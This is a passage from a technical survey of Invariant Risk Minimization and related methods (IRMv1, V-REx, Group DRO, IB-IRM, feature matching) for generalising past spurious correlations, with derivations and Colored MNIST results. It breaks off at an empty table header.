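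wₑ = (1/(σ² + 1), σ²/((σ² + 1)c)).

Its second weight grows as c shrinks, because it has to restore x₂ to full size. With σ² = 10, the squared distance is about 0.83(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and over 8,000 at c = 0.01. At c = 0 it drops to 0, because the representation no longer contains x₂ and (1, 0) is optimal. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at c = 0, the correct solution, and gradient descent would push c away from it.

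Multiplying through by the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the inverse that causes the trouble:

D = |E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]|².

D measures how badly w violates the normal equations of least squares, which hold exactly when w is optimal. In the example, D = c²σ⁴, or 100c² when σ² = 10, which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

Training could shrink the new penalty without making the predictor any more invariant, because halving Φ and doubling w divides the penalty by four but leaves every prediction unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and training only Φ. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors training can learn, because Φ can absorb any invertible change that training would have made to w.

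If the fixed classifier is (1, 0, …, 0), only the first feature affects the prediction. Φ can therefore output a single number, with w fixed at 1, so that Φ is the whole predictor. This is enough to test invariance when the representation and classifier are both linear. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor can be split into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if rescaling the predictor would not reduce its error in any environment.

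For the predictor ax₁ + bx₂ in the three-variable example, this condition is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The condition can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments leave only two candidates, the predictor that always outputs 0 and the causal predictor x₁. The causal predictor has the lower error, so it is the solution.

The last step extends the penalty to other losses. With squared error, the derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1 is 2E[Φ(Φ − Y)], which is twice the violation of the normal equation. Other losses have no normal equations, but they do have this derivative. IRMv1 therefore chooses Φ to minimise

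Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The penalty is zero if, in each environment, multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. For a nonlinear network, this is weaker than the original constraint, because the outputs can have the right scale overall while individual predictions are wrong in ways that cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this gap but left open its consequences, which later proved to be serious.

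Each training step runs a batch from each environment through the network and multiplies the outputs by a dummy weight fixed at 1. The program splits each batch in half, computes the derivative of the average loss with respect to the dummy weight on each half, and multiplies the two derivatives. It then adds λ times this product to the average loss, sums over the environments, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. It uses two halves because the product of two independent estimates gives the correct penalty on average, whereas squaring one noisy derivative would overestimate it.

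### How many environments?

Two environments were enough in the three-variable example, but the general theorem needs more. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that Y = γ·Z₁ + noise, where Z₁ is a set of hidden variables, and that the inputs are a linear mixture of Z₁ with other variables, from which a linear map can recover Z₁. The other variables can be correlated with the noise, as effects of Y are. Suppose there are d inputs and a linear representation that keeps r independent combinations of them. If it supports an invariant predictor across more than

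d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments, then the predictor is invariant across all environments.

With ten inputs, the theorem requires more than 7 environments if r = 5 and more than 19 if r = 1. Unlike the guarantees for ICP, it allows mixed inputs and does not require Gaussian data or particular interventions. But few image datasets have enough environments to meet its condition, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear networks. They hoped that two environments would often be enough in practice.

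In linear simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, IRMv1 estimated the weights on the causes and on the effects more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight versions of the task, including those with hidden confounders and mixed inputs.

### Colored MNIST

The early tests of IRMv1 on neural networks, from 2019 and 2020, were encouraging, but the experimenters had added the spurious correlations themselves. Later proofs and benchmarks were much less encouraging.

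The best-known test is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but swapped the colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in training and only 10% in the test.

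The label noise is essential because without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and the network would have less reason to use colour. The table gives percent accuracy, with standard deviations over ten runs for the trained networks.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
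| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM does worse than guessing because it learns a rule that is reversed in the test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In the pooled training data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The best guess follows colour when the two disagree, and following colour still gives the best guess when they agree. The ideal ERM predictor therefore always follows colour and is wrong on 90% of the test examples.

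The actual ERM network differed slightly from this ideal. Its training accuracy was 87.4%, while the most accurate rule based on colour and shape together is right 85% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a network with training accuracy above 85% has started to memorise individual images.

The IRMv1 penalty works here because colour predicts the label with different accuracy in the two training environments. A network that used only colour and fitted the pooled data would assign 85% probability to each label it predicted. It would be right 80% of the time in one environment, where scaling its outputs down would reduce the loss, and 90% of the time in the other, where scaling them up would reduce it. The derivatives of the loss with respect to this scale are about +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the squared derivative,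 is 0.0075 in each environment before multiplying by λ. A network that used only shape would assign 75% probability to its predictions and be right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty would be zero. Switching from colour to shape raises the average cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.56, so shape gives the lower total loss once λ is greater than about 19.

IRMv1 was 50 points more accurate than ERM on the test environment and 6 points less accurate than the greyscale network. Its test accuracy was 4 points below its training accuracy, which suggests it still used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues checked how often each label occurred at each output value and found that this relation varied less across environments for IRMv1 than for ERM. It still varied at extreme output values, possibly because few examples had them.

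The 75% ceiling applies only to predictors that ignore colour. Someone who knew about the reversal could predict the opposite of what the colour indicated in training and be right 90% of the time. But nothing in the training data shows that the correlation will reverse, and ignoring colour is safer if the correlation could change in any direction.

The comparison also favoured IRMv1. According to *Fishr* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings by a random search over 50 trials. Kamath and colleagues add that the selected network was the one with the highest minimum accuracy across all environments, including the test environment, whereas the ERM settings were arbitrary. The 66.9% result therefore shows that some settings of IRMv1 can largely remove the reliance on colour, but not that someone without labelled test data could have found them.

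### Varying the experiment

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, changed one property of Colored MNIST at a time. They first varied how much the rate at which colour disagreed with the label differed between the two training environments, keeping the average rate at 20%. When the rates were equal, no algorithm could tell from the data that colour was the spurious feature. IRMv1 did better than ERM as soon as the rates differed at all, and better than chance once they differed by at least 5 percentage points. As the difference grew, IRMv1's accuracy approached the 70.6% achieved by a greyscale network.

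They then made the relation between shape and label vary too, by giving the two environments different amounts of label noise. A difference of 5 points did not reduce test accuracy, which was 70.4%, compared with 66.2% for equal noise. But when the noise rates differed by 10 points, the same as the difference between the rates of colour disagreement, accuracy fell to about 50%. With larger differences, it fell towards the level of ERM.

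IRMv1 therefore seems to rely on whichever feature has the steadier relation to the label, causal or not. This is expected from the penalty, but it could cause problems in real data. For example, if doctors' error rates varied more between hospitals than the association between stain and diagnosis did, the penalty could push a network towards using the stain.

The table shows test accuracy in percent for several other variations. The last column is for ERM on data without the spurious feature.

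| Variation | ERM | IRMv1 | No spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour weaker than shape in training | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No label noise | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |
| Five classes, each with its own colour | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| Ten classes, each with its own colour | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Sentences, with punctuation as the "colour" | 30.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |

In the first row, colour disagreed with the label in 45% and 35% of the training examples, so shape was the better predictor. ERM still lost 10 points by using colour, while IRMv1 lost none. When the rates of colour disagreement always ranged from 10% to 30%, increasing the number of environments from two to ten changed accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 68.4%. IRMv1 fell further behind the greyscale network as the number of classes increased.

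The result without label noise is the least favourable to IRMv1, which was slightly less accurate than ERM despite training for 10,000 steps instead of 500. Both were much less accurate than the greyscale network. Choe and colleagues suggest that shape was so predictive that the differences in colour provided too little signal for the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that ERM makes sense when some predictor has zero error in every environment, since that predictor also has zero training error. The case without noise matters because people agree on the label of most photographs, so many image datasets are closer to it than to the original Colored MNIST.

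For the test on text, Choe and colleagues used sentences labelled as positive or negative. They usually ended positive sentences with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark, then reversed this pattern in the test data. IRMv1 almost exactly matched a model trained without the added punctuation, but that model was only 61.5% accurate, partly because about 25% of the labels were wrong. The result is weak evidence that the method works on text in general, because the test set had only about 290 sentences and the settings were again chosen partly by their accuracy on the reversed data.

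### Difficulties in training

Other people found these results hard to reproduce. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the Colored MNIST experiment, reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% in the test, but only after many attempts with different settings, and the outcome still depended on the random seed. The network behaved like ERM when λ was too small and gave the same output for every image when λ was too large. Such an output can have zero penalty, and the network never recovered from it, so accuracy stayed at 50%.

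The remedy was to start with little or no penalty and increase it later. In Arjovsky and colleagues' settings, λ jumped to about 91,257 after 190 of the 501 training steps. *Fishr* kept these exact values to match the original experiment. The timing matters a great deal, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that the best moment to increase the penalty is after the network has learned useful features but before it starts to memorise the training images.

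Memorisation makes the penalty useless because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a loss near zero in every environment. Rescaling its outputs then barely changes the loss, so the penalty is also near zero, whichever features the network uses. ERM alone eventually drove the IRMv1 penalty down in this way. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) gives a theoretical analysis in which IRM reduces to ERM when the network overfits. In its experiments, IRM methods that had worked well performed much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data. This limitation is serious because modern networks are usually large enough to memorise their training sets.

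Even without memorisation, gradient descent may not reach the invariant solution. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) mapped the IRMv1 objective for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The objective often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one, so a method that only decreases it can get stuck near the ERM solution.

A labelled sample from the test environment would make it easier to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, but then the test would no longer measure performance on an unseen environment. The independent programmer stopped training when accuracy was acceptable in all the environments, including the test one, and admitted that this was bad practice. Reserving another environment for these decisions would be sounder, and would raise the minimum number of environments to four: two for training, one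 for validation and one for testing.

To measure how much this matters, Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the original Colored MNIST task, using squared error and 100 random settings. IRMv1 generally had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the network that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training environments had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0, halfway between the two labels.

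## When Invariant Risk Minimization fails

Better optimisation and more data might overcome the training problems above, but Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. The proofs use very simple models, so it is often unclear how far they apply to real networks.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a label y that is +1 or −1 and two sets of features that depend on it:

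C := y·μ + noise,

S := y·νₑ + noise.

C contains the invariant features, because μ is the same in every environment. S contains the spurious features, because νₑ varies between environments. The input x is a function of C and S that loses no information about either.

Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the case where the input x is a linear function of k spurious features and any number of invariant ones. They prove that the solution to the IRM objective is then the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than k training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had shown that a certain number of environments is enough, but not that IRM fails with fewer.

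For example, suppose there are k = 2 spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, and all the noise has variance 1. The two training countries have ν₁ = (2, 1) and ν₂ = (1, 2). Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the features has an average of 3y and a variance of 2 in both. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both countries and satisfies the IRM constraint.

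The sum also lowers the training loss. If C is a single feature with μ = 1, a predictor that uses C alone is right 84% of the time. Adding the sum raises this to 99% in both countries, so IRM favors a predictor that includes it. In a new country with ν₃ = (−2, −1), the combined predictor is right only 7% of the time. The constraint also allows a predictor that ignores C and uses only the sum, which is 98% accurate in training and 2% accurate in the new country.

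A third training country would rule out the sum unless its two averages also added up to 3. When the noise is equal in every environment, a combination of spurious features survives only if its average is the same in all of them. Each environment after the first removes one direction, so with k spurious features, E environments leave k + 1 − E directions. For example, with ten spurious features and three environments, eight directions remain.

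Photographs probably have far more spurious features than any dataset has environments. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, colour, and two training environments, so it is just above the threshold. However, the exact threshold is specific to this model, and fewer environments may be enough if they vary in other ways.

### Invariance only near the training data

In the linear case, more environments eventually solve the problem. For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty but uses spurious features on unfamiliar data. It applies one of two rules, depending on the values of the spurious features:

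- Near the centre of either class in any training environment, it uses only the invariant features.
- Everywhere else, it uses all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

With 100 spurious features and noise of variance 1, a training example typically lies about 10 units from the centre of its class. If "near" means within 14.1 units, the theorem implies that fewer than 4 training examples in a million lie farther out. The predictor matches the ideal invariant one on all the others, so its penalty is tiny. On those few, its average loss is lower than the invariant predictor's, so it may even achieve a better value of the objective. The two predictors would be indistinguishable on any realistic training set.

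Suppose there are two training environments, and the class centres of a new environment are 20 units from every training class centre. Fewer than one new example in 100 million would fall in a region where the predictor ignores the spurious features, so it would behave like ERM on almost all of them. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error would be about 97.5% or more.

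This argument proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. To reach that solution, a network would have to learn an elaborate boundary around its training data, which would barely reduce the loss. But the argument does show that the penalty does not constrain a network's behaviour far from the training data, so its behaviour there depends on the architecture and the training method.

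Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. The construction does not apply to Colored MNIST, where red and green digits of both classes appear in every environment and only their proportions change. IRM therefore seems better suited to changes in how often familiar combinations occur than to new kinds of input.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

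Even when the environments overlap completely, IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can accept predictors that the full objective rejects. This happens because IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling all the outputs would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show this in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST.

Let the label be +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with it 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with it at a rate β, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. By symmetry, two numbers describe a predictor. It outputs a or −a when shape and colour indicate the same label, and b or −b when they conflict, with the sign given by shape. For squared error, rescaling does not help if

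a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two values of β holds for all of them. Further environments of this kind therefore rule out nothing more. The solutions come in two pairs:

- If a = b, the predictor ignores colour, and a is either 0 or 0.8.
- If a and b differ, they must add up to 1.25, and the values are 0.956 and 0.294 in either order.

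The full objective allows only the first pair. In the table, the loss is half the mean squared error, and colour is reversed when β = 0.9.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

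IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which depends on colour even more than the ERM solution does. Increasing λ moves the predictor steadily from the ERM solution towards this worse one. Adding more environments fixes this only if the average β is between about 0.29 and 0.71, where colour is nearly useless in training.

The IRMv1 solution is not invariant in the original sense. When it outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When it outputs 0.294, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. In both environments, 0.956 is too high and 0.294 is too low, and these errors cancel in the derivative that IRMv1 penalises.

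The original Colored MNIST avoids this problem because its labels are noisier. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the condition for the second pair becomes a² − 2a + 1.5 = 0, which has no real solution. In this model, the extra solutions exist only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time, so cleaner labels make IRMv1 less reliable.

The failure is also milder in accuracy than in loss. ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all predict from shape when the two bits conflict, so all three are right 90% of the time even when colour is reversed. They differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

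The full objective also has a weakness when there are several invariant predictors. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are both invariant. The loss of 0.3X₁ is 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses 0.3X₂. But as θ approaches its maximum of ⅓, X₂ is almost always zero, and the loss rises towards 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs 0.

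Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two environments can be enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the full IRM constraint everywhere. This holds when inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because they can vary differently outside the range of the training data.

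### When IRM improves on ERM

Exact invariance is usually impossible with limited data. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments in which colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and shape always disagrees 25% of the time. Changing these rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, can make the predictor that always outputs 0 the solution to the exact version of IRMv1.

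Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, therefore allow a small penalty ε and calculate how many examples each method needs. They first consider covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, so ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution. Suppose the choice is among |H| candidate predictors, with a loss of at most L. To come within t of the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

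(8L²/t²) · ln(2|H|/δ) examples for ERM, and (8L²/t²) · ln(4|H|/δ) for IRM.

IRM also needs enough examples to estimate the penalty, but this requirement is the smaller one when |H| is large. With a million candidates, L = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two methods need about 14,000 and 14,600 examples, so neither has much of an advantage.

IRM has an advantage over ERM when some features are effects of the label or share a hidden confounder with it. ERM uses these features no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM can come as close as desired to the predictor that ignores these features, with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², where ε sets the allowed error. But the number of environments must grow as nᵖ for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p. A quadratic relation with ten inputs would need on the order of 100 environments.

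Their experiments followed the same pattern, using versions of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label came from different sources. Neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better when the link came from selecting which images to include, which is a covariate shift. IRM did better when the label determined the colour, as in the original task, and when a confounder linked them. However, IRM's error in the confounded version was still 45%, barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

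A spurious correlation in training does not always harm ERM. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a binary classifier with two binary features, a noisy invariant feature and a shortcut. Regularised ERM follows the shortcut if it agrees with the label more often than the invariant feature does in the pooled training data. Following the shortcut hurts only if it becomes less accurate than the invariant feature in the new environment, and accuracy falls below chance only if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

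Li's condition explains both of Kamath and colleagues' examples. In the original Colored MNIST, colour is the more accurate feature in training, so ERM relies on it. In the other example, colour is right 77.5% of the time and shape 90%, so ERM relies on shape. More data makes ERM more likely to choose the shortcut in the original task. If it must choose between using only colour and using only shape, Li's bound implies that with 1,000 examples it chooses colour at least 99.3% of the time. When the invariant feature is perfect, ERM still gives the shortcut some weight but makes no errors. Real networks do worse because they must first learn to recognise shapes from pixels.

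Two other papers from 2026 consider how much data is enough, though for ERM and regularised training rather than IRM. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a requirement of the form A/E + B examples per environment, where E is the number of environments. Adding environments reduces the number needed from each, but never below B. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a guarantee for small datasets that becomes tighter as the penalty on model complexity increases.

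Both bounds on the error in a new environment include a term for how far that environment is from the training environments, and more training data cannot reduce this term. For a loss between 0 and 1, the term is at least 1.6 in Colored MNIST, so the bounds give no useful limit on the error under a reversal of that size. They relax the conditions for learning reliably from the training environments, but not the conditions for predicting well after a large shift.

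### Six linear tests

Failures on images can have many causes, so *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small problems with known, linear solutions. The team included three of the four people who proposed IRM. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time the spurious features are shuffled between examples, so any predictor that relies on them does badly.

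The first problem is a regression that predicts a target from both its causes and its effects. The second imitates classifying cows and camels, with a background signal 100 times as large as the animal signal. In the third, the invariant features separate the classes by a small margin and the spurious features by a large one. The other three problems are "scrambled" versions of these, which apply a random rotation so that no single input corresponds to a feature. The table averages the test errors over the three environments. The oracle is ERM trained on data with the spurious features shuffled.

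| Problem | Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | Squared error | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Causes and effects, scrambled | Squared error | 13.3 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | Misclassified | 42% | 45% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | Misclassified | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | Misclassified | 48% | 49% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | Misclassified | 48% | 49% | 0% |

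IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on the regression problems, and two alternative methods solved none of the other problems. These failures are more informative than those on images, because the problems are tiny and a linear model can solve them all. Aubin and colleagues chose the settings using only data with the training correlations, so IRMv1 lacked the advantage it had in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

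The results of varying the number of environments partly agree with Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. On the small-margin problem, IRMv1 became nearly optimal with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. On the regression problem, three environments were enough, and adding spurious features did not worsen performance. On the cows and camels problem, ERM did better than IRMv1 even with more environments.

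### Adding an information bottleneck

The cow and camel problem is difficult because the animal's features determine the label completely. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features fully informative, because once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They argue that this is true of most datasets labelled by people, who look at the animal and not the grass. It is also true of the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, on which they report that both ERM and IRM fail.

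In a simple example, an invariant feature X₁ is 0 or 1 and equals the label. A spurious feature X₂ usually equals X₁, but how often it does varies between environments. The rule "predict 1 if 2X₁ + X₂ is greater than 1.5" makes no errors in any training environment, so no other classifier can do better and the rule counts as invariant. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule it out. But if X₂ is 3 in a new environment, the rule predicts 1 regardless of the label.

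Ahuja and colleagues' remedy, IB-IRM, adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that retain less information about the input. Among the invariant predictors whose error is below a chosen threshold, IB-IRM selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy. If X₂ equals X₁ 90% of the time, the score 2X₁ + X₂ has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while X₁ alone has 1 bit, so IB-IRM drops X₂. It cannot use X₂ alone, which also has 1 bit, because it would then be wrong 10% of the time.

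The guarantee assumes that the invariant features in new environments stay within the range seen in training. Classification requires some assumption like this. If every training animal is clearly a cow or clearly a camel, many boundaries separate the two perfectly, and the data do not determine which is right for an animal in between. Linear regression does not have this problem, because a line fitted in one range also determines the predictions outside it.

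Low entropy is a poor guide when the spurious feature is the simpler one. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give two examples in which IB-IRM fails:

- The spurious feature influences the invariant one. It is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other, and the invariant feature is 1 higher or lower. The label is the sign of the invariant feature, so the sign of the spurious feature also predicts it perfectly. Because the spurious feature is constant within each environment, its entropy is zero. In the test environment it is always 1, while the invariant feature is −1 or 3, so half the predictions are wrong.
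- The label determines the spurious feature. The invariant feature takes six equally likely values, with an entropy of 2.58 bits. The spurious feature takes only two values in each environment, one for each label, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-IRM selects it, and every prediction is wrong when its relation to the label reverses.

In both cases the spurious feature separates the classes perfectly in all the training environments, so no invariance test can reject it. This may be common in images, because a large set of spurious features can usually separate the classes perfectly in a small number of environments.

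Deng and Jia's solution, counterfactual supervision, uses human labels to check whether a predictor relies on spurious features. It first trains a low-entropy predictor and splits the input into the part the predictor uses and the part it ignores. It then makes two versions of one example, one with the used part set to a very low value and one with it set to a very high value, leaving the rest unchanged. A person labels both versions. If the labels are the same, the used part must be spurious, so the method removes it and trains again on what is left. If the labels differ, the method keeps the predictor.

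For linear classification, Deng and Jia prove that this finds the right features in both cases above, even with a single environment. On their version of Colored MNIST, it reached 60.0% accuracy on the reversed colours, compared with 9.9% for ERM, 20.4% for IRM and 43.8% for IB-IRM. IRM's 20.4% is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues obtained with the same rates of colour and label noise, which is further evidence that IRM depends heavily on its settings.

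The comparison favours counterfactual supervision because it uses a person's answers about whether a feature matters. The other methods don't have these answers, and IRM has to infer which features matter from differences between environments. Counterfactual supervision also needs edited examples that a person can recognise. In a linear model, it is easy to change one feature without changing the others, but pushing a learned feature of a photograph to an extreme value could produce an image that shows neither a cow nor a camel.

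## Other invariance penalties and training without environment labels

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is designed to make the same classifier the best one in every environment. Other methods compare simpler quantities across environments, such as the average loss, the features or the gradients. The table gives their penalties for two environments, omitting constant factors. For each environment, R is the average loss, Z denotes the features the network computes, g is the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and v is the variance of the gradients of individual examples. Training minimises the average loss plus a multiple of the penalty.

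| Method | Compared across environments | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Average loss | (R₁ − R₂)² |
| MMD, simplest form | Mean features | ‖mean Z₁ − mean Z₂‖² |
| CORAL | Covariances of the features | ‖Cov Z₁ − Cov Z₂‖² |
| Domain-adversarial training | Whole feature distributions | −(loss of a second network that guesses the environment from Z) |
| IGA | Average gradients | ‖g₁ − g₂‖² |
| Fishr | Variances of gradients | ‖v₁ − v₂‖² |

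Two further methods use no penalty. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the larger of R₁ and R₂ without trying to make them equal. The AND-mask changes how training updates the weights.

### Equal losses and worst losses

V-REx, the method proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimises

Σ Rₑ + β · (variance of Rₑ across the training environments).

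In Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour and fits the pooled data has a loss of 0.51 where colour is right 80% of the time and 0.34 where it is right 90% of the time. A network that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56 in both environments. The variance of the loss across environments is 0.0075 for the colour network and zero for the shape network. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the shape network once β is above about 37, even though that network has a higher loss in both training environments.

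This can help in new environments because the average loss is linear in the data distribution. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% and 10% of the training examples and in 90% of the test examples, and 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. The test loss of any predictor is therefore 8R₁ − 7R₂. This is 1.72 for the colour network, but if R₁ and R₂ are equal, the test loss equals the training loss. The argument works only if the test environment differs from the training environments in the same way that they differ from each other. Even then, a remaining gap of 0.01 between the training losses changes the test loss by about 0.07.

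Requiring equal losses across the training environments also solves the two-bit problem, in which IRMv1 relied on colour even more than ERM did. In this problem, each predictor's loss depends linearly on the rate at which colour predicts the wrong label, so a predictor with equal losses in the two training environments has the same loss whatever that rate is. The best such predictor ignores colour, and V-REx selects it when β is very large.

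Group DRO minimises

the largest Rₑ among the training groups.

This protects against any mixture of the groups, but a mixture can't have negative weights such as the −7 above. If the groups are the two Colored MNIST environments, a colour network that is 80% confident has losses of 0.50 and 0.36. The shape network's loss is 0.56 in both, so Group DRO selects the colour network, whose worst loss is lower. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for Group DRO and 68.7% for V-REx, although V-REx used settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen partly by test accuracy.

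The choice of groups makes a large difference. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines each group by the label and the spurious feature together. One of its datasets has 4,795 training photographs of birds, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background gets those 56 wrong, so it has a high worst-group loss. But defining groups this way requires somebody to label the background of every training photograph, not just record where each photograph came from.

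Like IRMv1, Group DRO fails if the network memorises the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare. With ordinary settings, ERM and Group DRO were both 41.1% accurate on the worst test group. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, raised Group DRO's accuracy to 86.7% but lowered ERM's to 37.8%.

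V-REx has a different weakness. It penalizes differences in loss between environments even when they come from unavoidable noise rather than a spurious feature. In the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the causal predictor has losses of 10 and 20 because the noise in Y doubles. The pooled least-squares predictor, which relies mostly on X₂, has losses of 0.92 and 0.96. Its losses have both a lower average and a lower variance, so it scores better under V-REx at every β. In simulations with changing noise, V-REx performed poorly while IRM succeeded.

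If the noise is the same in every environment, equal losses across environments can be enough to identify causes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves this for linear models in which separate environments fix each input at three different values. With the wrong coefficients, the squared error is a quadratic function of the fixed value, and a quadratic can take the same value at most twice, so the losses can't be equal at all three.

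V-REx can also respond to covariate shift, which IRM largely ignores. It did better than IRMv1 on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between environments. But it was hard to tune. In a random search over 340 settings on strongly unbalanced versions, V-REx beat chance in only 2% to 24% of trials, and IRMv1 never did.

### Equal feature distributions

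MMD, CORAL and domain-adversarial training encourage features to have similar distributions in every environment. CORAL compares only covariances, though many implementations also compare means. The full version of MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between examples, to compare more than the means. Domain-adversarial training trains a second network to identify the environment from the features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult.

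All three methods can make the classifier worse when label proportions differ between environments, because they force the distributions to match. The usual remedy is to match the distributions separately for each label, so that cows in one environment are compared with cows in another.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, show that this isn't enough either. In their counterexample, the label is 1 if a hidden quantity c is at least 0. The network receives x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α depends on the environment. For example, c could be the temperature of some water in °C, and the label whether the water is at or above freezing. Then x₁ is the water's temperature on a thermometer that reads α degrees too high, and x₂ is the same thermometer's reading in melting ice. Within each range below, all values are equally likely.

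| Environment | α | c, label 1 | c, label 0 | x₁, label 1 | x₁, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
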